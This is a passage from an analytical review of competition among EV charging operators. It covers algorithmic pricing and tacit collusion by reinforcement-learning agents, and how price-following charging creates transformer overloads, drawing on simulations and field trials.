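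In a simple example, two fast-charging sites are on opposite sides of a road, with ten chargers each. Electricity costs them 20 cents per kWh, and each car takes 40 kWh. Drivers go to the cheaper site unless it is full, and nobody pays more than 80 cents per kWh. If eight cars come in an hour, either site could serve them all, and the price falls to 20 cents, as in Bertrand's model of price competition.

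If fifteen cars come, the more expensive site still gets the five that don't fit at the cheaper one. If both sites charge 80 cents, they share the cars and earn an average of €180 each. A site that drops to 79 cents fills its chargers and earns €236, so the sites keep undercutting each other. But each further cut brings a smaller gain. At 50 cents a full site earns €120, the same as it could earn from the five leftover cars at 80 cents. Below 50 cents, a site earns more by going straight back to 80. The rival then raises its price to 79 and prices start falling again, a pattern called an Edgeworth cycle.

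No pair of fixed prices is a Nash equilibrium here. If both sites priced at cost, either could raise its earnings from nothing to €120 an hour by charging 80 cents. There is a mixed equilibrium in which each site picks its price at random between 50 and 80 cents, averages about 62, and earns €120 an hour. Two sites with no understanding between them therefore charge about three times their energy cost at busy times.

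Karlsson and Grauers (2024), in *Agent-Based Investigation of Competing Charge Point Operators for Battery Electric Trucks*, simulated two operators at one truck stop in Ödeshög, on the motorway between Helsingborg and Stockholm, in a future where all long-haul trucks are electric. Every day 499 trucks stop there and take 525 kWh each during the driver's compulsory 45-minute break. Drivers compare prices and queues, and count each minute of waiting as €1.50. The operators pay €0.08 per kWh for electricity and may not charge less than €0.081. They adjust their hourly prices and number of chargers through a partly random search, not reinforcement learning. They take turns trying small changes, rerun the same day, and keep the changes if profit has not fallen.

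The price stayed at the floor for most of the day and rose to about €0.41, five times the cost of the electricity, in the afternoon rush. Karlsson and Grauers calculate that extra chargers for a rush of two and a half hours begin to pay for themselves at roughly this price. When the price goes higher, an operator builds more chargers, which brings it down again. Each operator had 12 or 13 chargers on average, and the longest expected wait was about a minute and a half.

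When Karlsson and Grauers fixed the number of chargers at 12 per operator, queues formed and rush-hour prices rose. With 13 each, the queues disappeared and the rush-hour price was only about €0.095. Although the model doesn't link prices to the grid, this result suggests that if a DSO restricted two competing sites in their busiest hours, losing the equivalent of one charger each might be enough to turn low prices into high ones.

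Karlsson and Grauers also derived when a small price cut pays. Suppose both operators charge *p*, electricity costs *c*, and demand would occupy a share *k* of all the chargers, where *k* is between one half and one. A slightly lower price fills the operator's own site, raising its use from *k* to 1. The cut pays if it is smaller than

(*p* − *c*)(1 − *k*)

Even at *k* = 0.9, operators that change prices in steps of €0.001 will push each other down to about €0.09. Prices fall much closer to cost than in the two-site example, where *k* was 0.75 and they never fell below two and a half times cost. The difference arises mostly because these operators can rise above their rival's price only one small step at a time, so they never try the large increase that restarts an Edgeworth cycle. Queuing would put some limit on such an increase, since a truck driver would wait 35 minutes to save €0.10 per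 kWh, but the simulation doesn't show where that limit lies.

Karlsson and Grauers found a reason why their simulated market never settled. They took three combinations of prices and charger numbers from their runs, and each beat one of the others and lost to the third, as in rock, paper, scissors. Adding a rule that made the operator with fewer chargers try undercutting throughout the rush hour lowered the peak price to just under €0.30 but hardly changed off-peak prices.

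### How Q-learners keep prices high

Scarce chargers can keep prices high without any coordination. In tacit collusion, firms hold prices above the competitive level without agreement or communication, typically because each would lose by undercutting the others. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) is the best-known demonstration with learning software. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) describes its set-up. Two Q-learning programs each choose among 15 prices based on what both charged in the previous period. Each program has 3,375 estimates to learn, one for each price in each of 225 possible situations. Capacity is unlimited, and the cheaper firm attracts more customers but not all of them.

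Memory lets a program detect and respond to a rival's price cut. The Q-learners learned to respond by lowering their own prices and then returning to high ones. Figures for the same kind of market from *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) show why even a short punishment is enough to make undercutting unprofitable. With a unit cost of 1, each firm earns 0.223 per period at the competitive price of 1.473 and 0.337 at the monopoly price of 1.925. If its rival charges 1.925, a firm does best by undercutting to about 1.66, which earns it 0.41 for one period, a gain of 0.07. If both firms then charge the competitive price for one period, the firm earns 0.11 less than it would have at the monopoly price, which is more than it gained by undercutting.

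The collusion index places a profit on this scale:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit that the programs earn, π_N the profit in the competitive Nash equilibrium and π_M the monopoly profit. An average profit of 0.28, halfway between the two, gives an index of 0.5.

A high index may also result from poor learning. A program that has tried low prices only at unlucky moments may keep charging a high price because it hasn't learned that a lower one would earn more, much as the two operators who shared the cheap hour never found out that the other hour was better. Frick points out that a firm that charges a high price whatever its rival does is easy to exploit.

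One of Deng and colleagues' experiments supports this objection. They trained two Q-learners together, stopped one from learning further, and put it in a market with a newcomer using a deep method. The Q-learner kept charging 1.75 to 1.80, near the monopoly price. The newcomer settled at about 1.60 and mostly earned more than a monopolist's share, while the Q-learner's index was around zero. Effective punishment would have made this steady undercutting unprofitable. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, reports that collusion broke down when programs ran outside the environment they had trained in, and that Q-learners that explored enough did not collude at all. It also reports little evidence that firms use Q-learning for pricing on any scale.

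Q-learning is also very slow. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about a million periods to learn, which would take more than a century if prices changed once an hour.

### Deep learners

Deep methods, which replace the table of estimates with neural networks, can learn faster, but researchers disagree about whether they collude. Deng and colleagues compared Q-learning with PPO and a deep Q-network (DQN) by pairing identical programs in three markets and running each experiment 20 times. A DQN estimates the value of each price with a neural network and learns from a random sample of past experience. The table gives the approximate collusion index.

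| | Customers lean towards the cheaper firm | Cheaper firm takes all | Cheaper firm takes all, up to a capacity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DQN | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| PPO | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |

Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to how the programs use experience. Q-learning updates after every period and can settle on a high price that has just worked, whereas learning from shuffled or batched data disrupts such patterns. The information available to the programs also mattered, as Q-learners that stored only their own last price, and not their rival's, ended up close to the competitive price.

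The model in the right-hand column leaves out the mechanism that keeps prices up at full sites, although it looks like the one that fits charging. When the cheaper firm reaches its limit, the customers it turns away leave the market, so the more expensive firm still sells nothing. In the two-site example, the five leftover cars would drive home. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 study of the same three kinds of market, found collusion among deep learners in every capacity-limited case and mixed results when customers only leaned towards the cheaper firm. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) also found that PPO and DQN agents charged more than the competitive price without being told to.

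Frick tested directly whether pricing programs punish a rival's price cut. He used soft actor-critic (SAC), in which one network sets prices, another estimates their value, and the program earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. He let 100 pairs of programs learn for 50,000 periods. Then he switched learning off, forced one program to undercut for one period, and compared its profit over 100 periods with what it would have earned without the cut. The cut did not raise profit in 36% of the tests. In those cases the rival responded with a low price, and the two then matched each other's increases until prices returned to their earlier level. The average index was about 0.3, and individual runs ranged from 0.1 to 0.6.

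The 36% figure is hard to interpret on its own, because 41% of the cuts were unprofitable after 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level. This can happen without punishment, since no price change is profitable at a competitive equilibrium. An unprofitable cut is therefore a sign of collusion only when the price is also high. But the profitable cuts gained very little, typically a few hundredths of a per cent, so they would hardly tempt a real firm.

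With three firms, the average index fell to about 0.25, and price cuts were unprofitable in 30% of cases. Frick's programs learned about twenty times as fast as those of Calvano and colleagues, but 50,000 price changes at one per hour would still take nearly six years.

Frick also reports that PPO reached an index above 0.8 within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices regardless of what the rival did. Deng and colleagues measured an index near zero for PPO in almost the same market. Their PPO had only 15 prices to choose from and trained for 100,000 periods, and one of these differences may explain the gap. The name of an operator's algorithm is therefore a poor guide to how the operator will set prices.

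Prices can also stay high for a long time before reaching a competitive outcome. In a model where the low price always prevails eventually, Askenazi-Golan and colleagues proved that firms may choose slow-learning programs to prolong the profitable transition. An index measured at the end of training would not capture these high prices. The result requires that a firm lose more by keeping its price high against a low-priced rival than it could gain by undercutting a high-priced one. The researchers consider this condition characteristic of markets with capacity limits, but the two-site example suggests the opposite, since a high-priced site next to a full low-priced one still earns €120.

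### Two charging hubs in Tampa

Paudel and Das (2024), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion in Deep Reinforcement Learning Guided Price Competition*, extended this research to electric-vehicle charging. They simulated two identical hubs at a road junction in Tampa, Florida, each with 150 fast chargers and a large battery. They estimated demand from traffic counts at the junction, assuming a quarter of the cars were electric and 42% of those relied on public fast charging. The wholesale electricity prices came from PJM, a power market farther north, and covered a year from December 2021.

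A day before delivery, each hub commits itself to buying a certain amount of power for every hour. Then, hour by hour:

1. Each hub observes the number of cars looking for a charge, the day-ahead and real-time wholesale prices, its own purchase commitment, and the amount and cost of the energy in its battery.
2. Both hubs set their prices at the same time, between the lower of the two wholesale prices and twice that amount.
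3. Drivers choose the cheaper hub that has a free charger, and treat prices within 5% of each other as equal. If the cheaper hub is full and the other costs much more, some drive away without charging.
4. Each hub supplies its cars as cheaply as it can from its commitment, the real-time market and its battery. Its reward is the gross profit.

Paudel and Das trained the programs on 333 days, for up to two million simulated days, and tested them on the remaining 32, eight from each season. In the base case, both hubs used SAC with an ordinary neural network. On the test days, the hubs charged on average 1.38 times what they paid for power, and the median collusion index was 0.45.

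They then varied the learning method and the type of network. Across six pairings, the median index ranged from 0.18 to 0.45 in the body of the paper, though the abstract gives the lower end as 0.14. Paudel and Das call this low to moderate collusion, and compare it with an index above 0.7 for Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners and one of at most 0.02 in a later study of deep learners. Hubs using SAC set higher prices than hubs using DQN. Paudel and Das suspect that SAC's better exploration helped it find higher prices, but some studies have found less collusion with more exploration. The type of network made no clear difference to the average price. The index in the base case rose to 0.6 when no driver ever drove away. It rose by less when 50% more cars were looking for a charge and some still drove away.

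The word "collusion" depends here on where the index starts. Paudel and Das use

Δ = (π − π_C) / (π_M − π_C)

where π is the hubs' total daily profit and π_M their profit under full collusion, much as before. But π_C is their profit when price equals cost, which replaces the profit in a competitive equilibrium. With unlimited capacity, Bertrand's model makes the two the same. With limited capacity they can be far apart. In the busy hour of the two-site example, the equilibrium earns the sites €240 together, against €360 if both charged 80 cents. On Paudel and Das's scale that is an index of 0.67, with no collusion whatever. With thirteen cars instead of fifteen, it would be 0.46.

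The hubs must have filled up at least some of the time, because drivers leave uncharged only when the cheaper hub is full, and removing the option to leave changed the result. Both later experiments also match what ordinary competition would predict. If fewer drivers leave, or more arrive, the higher-priced hub gets more customers the cheaper one has no room for, so it has less reason to cut its price. In quiet hours, though, competition should bring the price down to cost, so the competitive index would be lower for a whole day than for its busiest hour. Working out how much of the 0.45 is due to capacity would require calculating the equilibrium for these hubs.

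Capacity can't explain everything, though. All six pairings competed in the same market and so faced the same equilibrium. Since their index ranged from 0.18 to 0.45, at least some of them were not pricing at that equilibrium. Either the SAC hubs had learned to set prices above the equilibrium level, or the DQN hubs were setting them below it.

The study offers no evidence that the hubs punished price cuts, because Paudel and Das didn't force one hub to undercut and observe the other's response. The hubs would also have had trouble detecting a cut, since they don't observe each other's past prices. At most, a hub might have detected that its battery was fuller than usual. Deng and colleagues' Q-learners priced near the competitive level when they lacked information about rivals' past prices, which makes learned punishment less likely here.

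π_C accounts for the cost of power but not of the chargers, so a hub with an index of zero would earn nothing towards its 150 chargers and would soon close. Karlsson and Grauers included the cost of chargers, and in their simulation rush-hour prices had to reach roughly five times the energy cost to pay for the last few. The upper end of the scale is also somewhat arbitrary. If both hubs charge the maximum, drivers have no cheaper hub to choose, so none leave, and full collusion means charging whatever maximum the modellers have set. The index of 0.45 is therefore safer to read as a measure of markup than of collusion.

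A second charging study supports the first. In *Algorithmic Collusion among EV Charging Stations with Independent Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained each station separately on its own local observations and customers' behaviour. The stations did not share rewards or communicate, but Zeng and colleagues still observed collusive behaviour. This set-up is closer to how rival companies operate than the cooperative ones common in charging research. Zeng and colleagues call for systematic ways of detecting such collusion. These would need to include a benchmark that accounts for full chargers.

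### Evidence from petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* as pricing software spread among them. According to Frick, average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted the software, while a station that adopted it alone saw no significant change. (Deng and colleagues cite a 2020 version of the study for a smaller figure, a 9% rise in the average station's margin.) If the software had only predicted demand better, a lone adopter should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that margins rose because of how the programs affected each other.

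Margins took a couple of years to rise. Human sellers in another petrol market took about as long to coordinate, but Q-learning and even Frick's programs would take much longer at one price change an hour. The stations' software may have learned in some other way, or started from historical data. Deng and colleagues note that nobody has directly shown that pricing programs collude on their own in a real market.

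Charging differs from petrol in ways that could push prices in either direction. A filling station shows its price on a large sign. The E&E News article *Gasoline prices influence drivers. It's not the same for EVs* describes a Tesla site where the price varied between 47 and 69 cents per kWh and drivers could see it only on the car's screen or a phone. One driver, asked whether he minded paying so much, said, "Not really." If few drivers compare prices, undercutting brings in few customers, and prices can stay high without punishment or collusion. Rival operators' software, however, can read a price in an app as easily as on a sign. Cars also occupy a charger for much longer than a pump, so charging sites fill up more easily, and this congestion alone can raise prices.

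### How far prices move load

Prices affect how much power the chargers draw, regardless of why operators set them. The best measurement of this effect comes from *The Impact of Dynamic Prices on Electric Vehicle Public Charging Demand* (Bernard, Hackett, Metcalfe, Panzone and Schein, 2025), a British field experiment in which a 15% price cut raised charging across the platform by 30% and a 40% cut raised it by 117%.

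The larger price cut also had more effect for its size. Charging rose by about 2% for every 1% off the price with the small cut, and by nearly 3% with the large one. Half of the increase came from drivers switching apps. Different apps often work at the same charger, so some of that charging may have happened at the same place and time anyway. If only the other half counts as extra load, the 40% cut still raised charging by nearly 60%.

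The effect on single sites could be considerably larger, because the increases are for the whole platform and only about a fifth of the chargers had a discount. If those chargers normally supplied a fifth of the energy and received all of the extra charging, their load would have risen almost fourfold under the 40% cut, even without counting the drivers who switched apps. This is a rough calculation from averages, and the discounted chargers may already have been busier than most, but it shows why a platform-wide figure is a poor guide to the load on a single transformer.

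Evison reports in *Study reveals dynamic pricing increases public charging use* that the response was stronger in lower-income areas and in cities. The largest increases were in the North and East of England.

These results also cast doubt on the Tampa model's assumptions about demand. Drivers in the model accept a high price as long as both hubs charge it, whereas the British drivers responded strongly to price. Real hubs that raised their prices together would probably lose customers to home charging, other sites or other times of day, so the most profitable joint price would be lower than the model implies. However, the experiment measured short-lived discounts, and drivers may respond differently to a lasting increase.

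The discounts in the experiment followed the national wholesale price. Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre that hosts the project's page, expects hours of surplus wind and solar power to become much more common by 2030. It warns of congestion on local low-voltage networks unless demand becomes more responsive. A discount tied to the national price makes demand more responsive, but it reaches every feeder in the country at the same hour, including those that are already heavily loaded.

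## Synchronised charging and new load peaks

When electricity is cheap across a whole country, the low price encourages charging everywhere at the same hour. If enough chargers run at once, they create a new load peak, which engineers call a rebound peak or herding. All the evidence on this comes from research on the grid. Some of these studies include aggregators or charging operators, but none includes rival operators whose programs learn while competing with each other.

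*Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how price-responsive charging affects local networks, of which 38 are simulations and six use field experiments or meter data. Almost all 44 report a new peak. Most find that the peak load roughly doubles, and a few find that it grows three- to fivefold. These multiples are hard to compare because some studies use a network without electric cars as the baseline, while others use cars that charge as soon as they arrive. Extra cars raise the peak whatever they pay for power, so only a comparison with charging on arrival isolates the effect of the price. Thirty-four of the simulations fix the price beforehand, which Hirth argues makes the peaks look too large.

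### From a cheap hour to an overload

The transformer in the earlier example is rated at 250 kVA, and its houses draw 200 kW at six in the evening and 80 kW at midnight. Several companies schedule the 11 kW chargers on the street. Each company's program picks the cheapest hours that give its cars the energy they need before they leave. All the programs receive the same hourly prices for the night, so the cheapest hour, midnight for example, is the same for all of them.

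When cars charged on arrival, their charging was spread out because people come home at different times. Now a car that arrives at five and a car that arrives at nine both wait until midnight, so most of that spread disappears. Eleven cars bring the midnight load to 201 kW, slightly more than the houses draw in the evening. Sixteen bring it to 256 kW and overload the transformer. On a street with a hundred houses, that would mean 11% and 16% of households charging at once. The studies in Hirth's review give similar figures, with a new peak appearing by the time 20% of households own an electric car, and often well before that.

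Plain timers can synchronise charging even if the companies don't communicate and their programs don't learn. Hirth reports a simulation by Wu and colleagues of a feeder in South Australia, where drivers on a time-of-use tariff set their cars to start charging when the cheap period begins, at about 1 a.m. A fleet of 1,000 cars then drew 3,688 kW at its peak, or 3.7 kW per car, compared with 871 kW on a flat tariff with cars charging on arrival.

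The effect on the transformers depended on how many drivers took up the time-of-use tariff. With electric cars at 80% penetration and a quarter of their owners on the tariff, the transformer load on the peak day fell from 133% to 125% of the rating because some charging moved out of the evening. On average days and days with high solar exports, however, the night-time spike raised the maximum load. In another simulation by the same group, in which every car owner used the tariff, 34 of the feeder's 56 transformers overloaded, compared with five under a flat tariff.

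Time-of-use and real-time tariffs both lead cars to charge at the same time, but for slightly different reasons. Under a time-of-use tariff with a six-hour cheap period, every hour in that period costs the same, and the cars start together only because most timers are set to its beginning. Spreading them across the period would cost drivers nothing extra. Under a real-time tariff, one hour is the cheapest, so moving a car to another hour adds a small cost that somebody has to bear.

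Even well-designed tariffs can synchronise charging and create new load peaks. Turk, Schittekatte and colleagues (2025) point out in *Designing Distribution Network Tariffs in the US* that time-of-use prices reflect differences in the cost of generation and wholesale power well enough to pull all charging into the cheap periods. The extra local load eventually raises network costs.

A formula from 1964 by Boiteux and Stasi shows how much capacity the loss of diversity uses up. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, write the size that a transformer needs as

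*q_T* = Σ (*q̄ᵢ* + *λKᵢσᵢ*)

where *q̄ᵢ* is the average peak demand of home *i*, *σᵢ* is how much its demand varies, and *λ* is a safety margin. *Kᵢ* measures how closely the home's ups and downs coincide with those of the whole group. A home charger raises *σᵢ* because it draws so much power. A tariff that makes everyone charge at once raises *Kᵢ*.

Suppose ten identical homes each have a load with a standard deviation *σ* of 3 kW, and the grid needs enough capacity above their average combined load to cover *λ* = 2 standard deviations of that combined load. This extra capacity is about 19 kW if the homes' loads vary independently and 60 kW if they all rise and fall together, even if the homes use no more energy than before. The ratio *K* of the combined load's standard deviation to the sum of the individual standard deviations is 1/√10, or about 0.32, in the first case and 1 in the second.

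### What happened in field trials

*Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, 2025) uses charging data from 96 British homes. The aggregator ev.energy scheduled the cars to charge when each home's tariff was low, typically between 11:30 p.m. and 5:30 a.m. Samende and colleagues ran the data through computer models of two networks, with 120 and 205 homes. They raised the share of homes with electric cars from 10% to 80%, and placed the cars near the transformer, far from it or at random. The load of the other homes stayed the same.

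With few cars, charging was spread over the cheap hours. From about 20% penetration, a distinct peak formed near 1 a.m., and above 30% it was consistently higher than the evening peak. At its largest, it was four times the evening peak in three of the four combinations of network and transformer, and 2.4 times in the fourth. The cars' position on the network hardly mattered, which is consistent with their timing causing the peak.

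Samende and colleagues found the same 30% threshold in every network and suggest that it may hold widely, but their design makes this result less surprising. The evening and night loads both grow with the number of homes, so a street with 205 homes should cross the threshold at about the same share as one with 120. Transformer size shouldn't affect the ratio between the two loads. Yet the smallest transformer produced the lower ratio, which Samende and colleagues attribute to loading conditions without explaining how.

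The highest multiples deserve some caution too. At 80% penetration the larger network has 164 cars, but the trial had only 96 homes, so the model presumably used some charging records more than once, and cars with the same record charge at exactly the same time. There was also no group of cars that charged on arrival. The fourfold increase is relative to an evening peak with little or no charging, but unmanaged cars would have raised that peak as well.

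A single aggregator scheduled all these cars, so a lack of communication between companies can't explain the peak. The aggregator scheduled charging to lower each customer's bill and didn't consider the load on the network. An operator that ran every charger on a street would probably produce the same peak if it paid nothing for overloads.

In July 2023, Bailey and colleagues randomly assigned the owners of 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada, to three groups for a trial that ran until December. Owners of 70 cars received a time-of-use reward of 3.5 Canadian cents per kWh for charging at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. This lowered the variable price of their electricity by about 19%. Owners of another 70 received the same reward at all hours but had to let an app adjust their charging times. Owners of the remaining 62, the control group, stayed on a flat price.

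Electric cars were too rare in Alberta for ten of them to share a real transformer, so Bailey and colleagues assigned ten cars from the same group to a "virtual transformer". Each day it had a random capacity between 12 and 24 kW, and the typical load of ten homes took up part of that. Any charging above the remaining capacity counted as a violation, measured in kWh. For the managed group, the app charged the cars one after another to stay within the remaining capacity where possible.

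| Change in capacity violations | Peak hours | Off-peak hours | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-of-use reward | −70% | +133% | about +10% |
| Managed charging | −66% | −20% | about −47% |

The percentages compare the estimated effect with each group's violations before the trial, and the 20% fall is too small to distinguish from chance. The whole-day figures come from adding the peak and off-peak estimates, since each period has twelve hours. Under the time-of-use reward, violations more than doubled only in the off-peak hours, not in total as Hirth's review states. Over the whole day, the reward mostly moved the overload from the evening into the night.

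With the time-of-use reward, the new peak on a transformer serving ten cars was on average 24% higher than the maximum demand in the control group. With managed charging, maximum demand was 17% lower than in the control group. A short, high overload also heats the windings more than the same excess energy spread over several hours.

The 24% increase is small compared with Samende and colleagues' factor of four, probably mainly because Bailey and colleagues compared the peak with that of cars charging freely. Their participants also responded only partly, charging 54% more in off-peak hours than before. The reward was small too, since the gap between peak and off-peak prices is 22 cents in Ontario, compared with about 50 Canadian cents under some Californian tariffs. Bailey and colleagues expect larger gaps to cause more crowding, and hourly prices to worsen it by leaving fewer cheap hours.

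Managed charging may have been less popular, since twenty cars left that group, compared with nine from the time-of-use group and three from the control group. Nine of the twenty dropped out after a password problem with Tesla's system, which affected the managed group most because its app contacted the cars more often. When Bailey and colleagues substituted the behaviour of control cars for that of all the missing cars, the reduction in peak-hour violations under managed charging shrank from 66% to 57%. Owners who stayed overrode the app in only 44 of 5,743 cases.

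Cars on a real transformer belong to neighbours, who may have more similar habits than ten randomly chosen drivers. Bailey and colleagues tested the effect of this similarity by grouping similar drivers together. Violations became more frequent both with and without the time-of-use reward, but the difference between the two cases hardly changed.

In a Dutch randomised trial with 600 households, which Hirth also reviews, a network charge on high consumption between 5 p.m. and 2 a.m. similarly moved charging to after 2 a.m. For groups of ten households, the new overloads outweighed the relief in the evening.

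### What the meters show

This crowding has already overloaded a transformer at a substation in a Danish residential area with many electric cars. *Scaling Demand-Side Flexibility Through Dynamic Tariffs* (Brylle, Andersen and Madsen, 2026) reports that the load rose to as much as 50% above the transformer's rating, at which point the windings produce more than twice as much heat as at full rated load. Of the overloaded hours, 76% fell between midnight and 6 a.m., which is only a quarter of the day. There was almost no overload between 5 and 9 p.m., when prices were highest.

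Customers there pay a wholesale price that changes every hour and a network tariff that changes at fixed times of day. The tariff is also lowest at night, so it adds to the simultaneous charging it should prevent.

Brylle and colleagues, one of whom works for the company that runs the network, use the substation to argue for network tariffs that respond to local load. According to Hirth, the measurements cover a single week in April 2025. There is no record of how the same cars would have charged at a flat price. One substation is enough to show that the problem exists outside simulations, but not how common it is.

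Becker, Smet and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of electric vehicles, heat pumps, and solar panels on low-voltage feeders*, used a much larger sample of homes. They had a year of quarter-hourly meter readings from 42,089 homes in Flanders, of which 1,924 had an electric car. They built artificial feeders by adding up the loads of randomly chosen homes, and repeated this 10,000 times for each feeder size.

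Feeders with no electric cars or heat pumps usually peaked at about 6 p.m. on a cold winter day. Where every home had a car that charged at more than 6.5 kW, the daily peak mostly came between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. Becker and colleagues suspect that the later peak comes from the Belgian habit of waiting for the cheaper night tariff, though they add that the saving has recently become much smaller.

The coincidence factor hardly changed, however. With ten homes on a feeder, it was about 0.4 with electric cars and 0.35 without, and with 250 homes it was about 0.2 in both cases. It would have been much higher if the cars had all charged together, so the drivers evidently charged on different nights or at different times of night, even though many seem to have been waiting for the same tariff.

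The feeder peak still doubled at 250 homes, from about 1 kW per home to 2 kW. A charger also raises the home's own peak, so the combined peak can double while the ratio between them, the coincidence factor, stays the same. A DSO that tracked only this factor would miss the increase.

In Becker and colleagues' study, each car with a fast home charger added about 2 kW to the peak on a feeder with 40 homes. Wu and colleagues' simulated cars on timers drew 3.7 kW each at their joint peak. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first is the increase in the whole feeder's peak, and some of that increase disappears when the peak moves to a quieter time of night. Still, the gap suggests that real drivers are less synchronised than simulated timers. The Flemish households had all asked for detailed metering, and 76% had solar panels, compared with 18% of the population. They probably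 paid more attention to their electricity use than most people, so the average household may be even less synchronised.

### Operators of public chargers

Most of this evidence is about charging at home. Brinkel and van Montfoort simulated public charging in a Dutch urban network with 650 households, using records of nearly 200,000 sessions at 380 stations in 2022. According to Hirth's summary, the operators schedule charging to take advantage of day-ahead wholesale prices. If every car were electric, the network would cost over 80% more than without electric cars, compared with 60% more if the cars charged on arrival. Following the price would therefore raise the extra cost by at least a third and the total cost by about an eighth. This effect is much less dramatic than a fourfold peak, but the expense is lasting and nobody in the wholesale market pays it.

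*Dynamic Grid Tariffs for Electric Vehicle Charging* (Brinkel, Markotić and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment in Utrecht in which price-based scheduling did not increase overloads. The aggregator Enervalis scheduled charging at public stations owned by the operator We Drive Solar. It minimised the cost of charging based on day-ahead prices and a network tariff that rose with the load on the local transformer. Across five local networks with 28 stations, the share of time with an overload fell from 1.6% with uncontrolled charging to 1.3%.

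The network tariff made little difference. In simulations with the same charging sessions, day-ahead prices alone reduced the overloaded time to 1.0%, and adding the tariff reduced it to 0.9%. High wholesale prices usually coincide with high local load, so an operator that avoids expensive hours also tends to avoid the transformer's busiest ones. Both simulated figures are lower than the real one mainly because the simulated scheduler knew exactly when each car would leave and how much energy it needed.

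The two Dutch results can both be right. Each network in Utrecht had only five or six charging stations, with too few cars to overload the transformer, so Brinkel and colleagues set a virtual limit 10% above the highest load forecast without cars. With so few cars, the grid has plenty of spare capacity when electricity is cheap. If every car were electric, the same response to the same prices would far exceed that capacity. The Utrecht measure also counts only how often the load exceeded the limit, not by how much, so a few very high peaks could go unnoticed.

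### Cars that skip a night

Some simulations find hardly any new peaks, because most cars don't need to charge every day. A car that uses 2,500 kWh a year needs about 7 kWh a day, which takes less than 40 minutes at 11 kW. If every owner on the street plugs in every evening, all the cars charge together at the start of the cheap period. If each owner plugs in only every fourth evening, the cars use the same energy and each charges for two and a half hours, but only a quarter of them are connected on an average night. It would then take about 44 cars, rather than eleven, for the average midnight load to exceed the houses' evening load.

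Hirth summarises two simulations of Danish networks in which Unterluggauer and colleagues studied synchronised charging. In a low-voltage network, charging bunched together at night, but the peak was higher than with uncontrolled charging in at most 0.5% of runs with hourly prices and a time-of-use network tariff, and in at most 1.4% of runs with the network tariff alone.

The second simulation covered Frederiksberg, a densely built area with 284 transformers, and assumed that every car there was electric. Even when all home charging was delayed to midnight, the peak rose by less than 32%, about as much as with uncontrolled charging. But when every car charged daily, or all of them charged on the same day, the peak rose by 183% to 215%, and between 108 and 178 transformers overloaded.

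Assumptions about how often people drive and plug in therefore explain part of the disagreement between studies. In *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks*, Hein, Wagner and colleagues (2026) simulated a rural German feeder where 30% of homes had an electric car, 30% had a heat pump, and every car commuted each weekday. The cars and heat pumps all followed the same wholesale price. In winter, the transformer load reached about 250% of its rating, against 112% when cars started charging at random times. The result varied only between 249% and 263% across 52 series of winter prices, so the exact prices seem to matter little as long as everyone follows the same ones.

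The heat pumps accounted for about 110 percentage points of that figure, and Hein and colleagues' results for higher numbers of cars suggest that the cars added about as much again. The overloads were concentrated on the longest branch of the feeder. The voltage at the far end of that branch fell below 90% of its normal value, which is outside the European limit.

Drivers who skip nights of charging protect the network only if they skip different nights. A time-of-use tariff is the same every night, so it gives them no reason to choose one night over another. Real-time prices do, because a windy night can be much cheaper than a calm one. In a Norwegian model by Brockmann and colleagues, which Hirth's review also covers, the coincidence factor for 100 cars was 0.20 with a flat price. It rose to 0.31 when the chargers followed hourly prices but the drivers plugged in regardless of price. When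 the drivers also waited for cheap nights, it reached 0.46, or 0.54 in the most extreme case. This behaviour could remove much of the protection that Unterluggauer and colleagues found.

### What learning could change

None of the trials tested learning operators, so the effect of such operators on these peaks can only be inferred. It depends largely on whether an overload costs the operator money.

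If it doesn't, better learning should make the peak worse. The Flemish drivers kept some diversity because they charged on different nights and at different times. A program that learns when each customer leaves can wait for the cheapest quarter-hour, and one that learns how many days a battery will last can wait for the cheapest night. Each improvement lowers the customer's bill and removes another source of diversity. The program also wouldn't learn from experience to avoid the peak. A transformer can run at 150% of its rating for some time and still deliver power, so the car leaves fully charged, the bill is low, and the program's high estimate of the value of midnight charging appears correct.

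Hirth's review includes one simulation with reinforcement learning, by Qu and colleagues, in which an aggregator sets hourly prices for 1,000 cars to maximise its profit. When 30% of the cars responded to price, the night-time peak was 25% lower than the evening peak with uncontrolled charging. When 50% responded, it was 25% higher, or 55% higher if the cars could also sell power back. The same reversal occurred in the Netherlands, where following the price helped with few cars but did harm with many. The aggregator had no rivals and the model didn't include an electricity network, so the study can't show how competing learners would affect a transformer.

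Learning can reduce the peak if crowding lowers the reward. In Rate and colleagues' simulation, the learners lost charging time in crowded slots and moved to others. A fee for overloads could have the same effect on a real network.

The size of the fee needed depends on the tariff. For the two operators who shared a cheap hour, it had to exceed the €8 price gap between their hours. Within a time-of-use period the price is constant, so even a very small fee could be enough to make a program move charging to a less busy hour. The programs might still all move to the same new hour, as simultaneous learners sometimes do, which would shift the peak from one in the morning to two.

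Differences between charging programs would help spread the load. Two suppliers whose timers start at different times in the cheap period, for example, would do this unintentionally and at no cost to drivers. These differences may be lost when many operators buy their software from the same supplier, as some already do for pricing.

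## How the price reaction damps or amplifies the peaks

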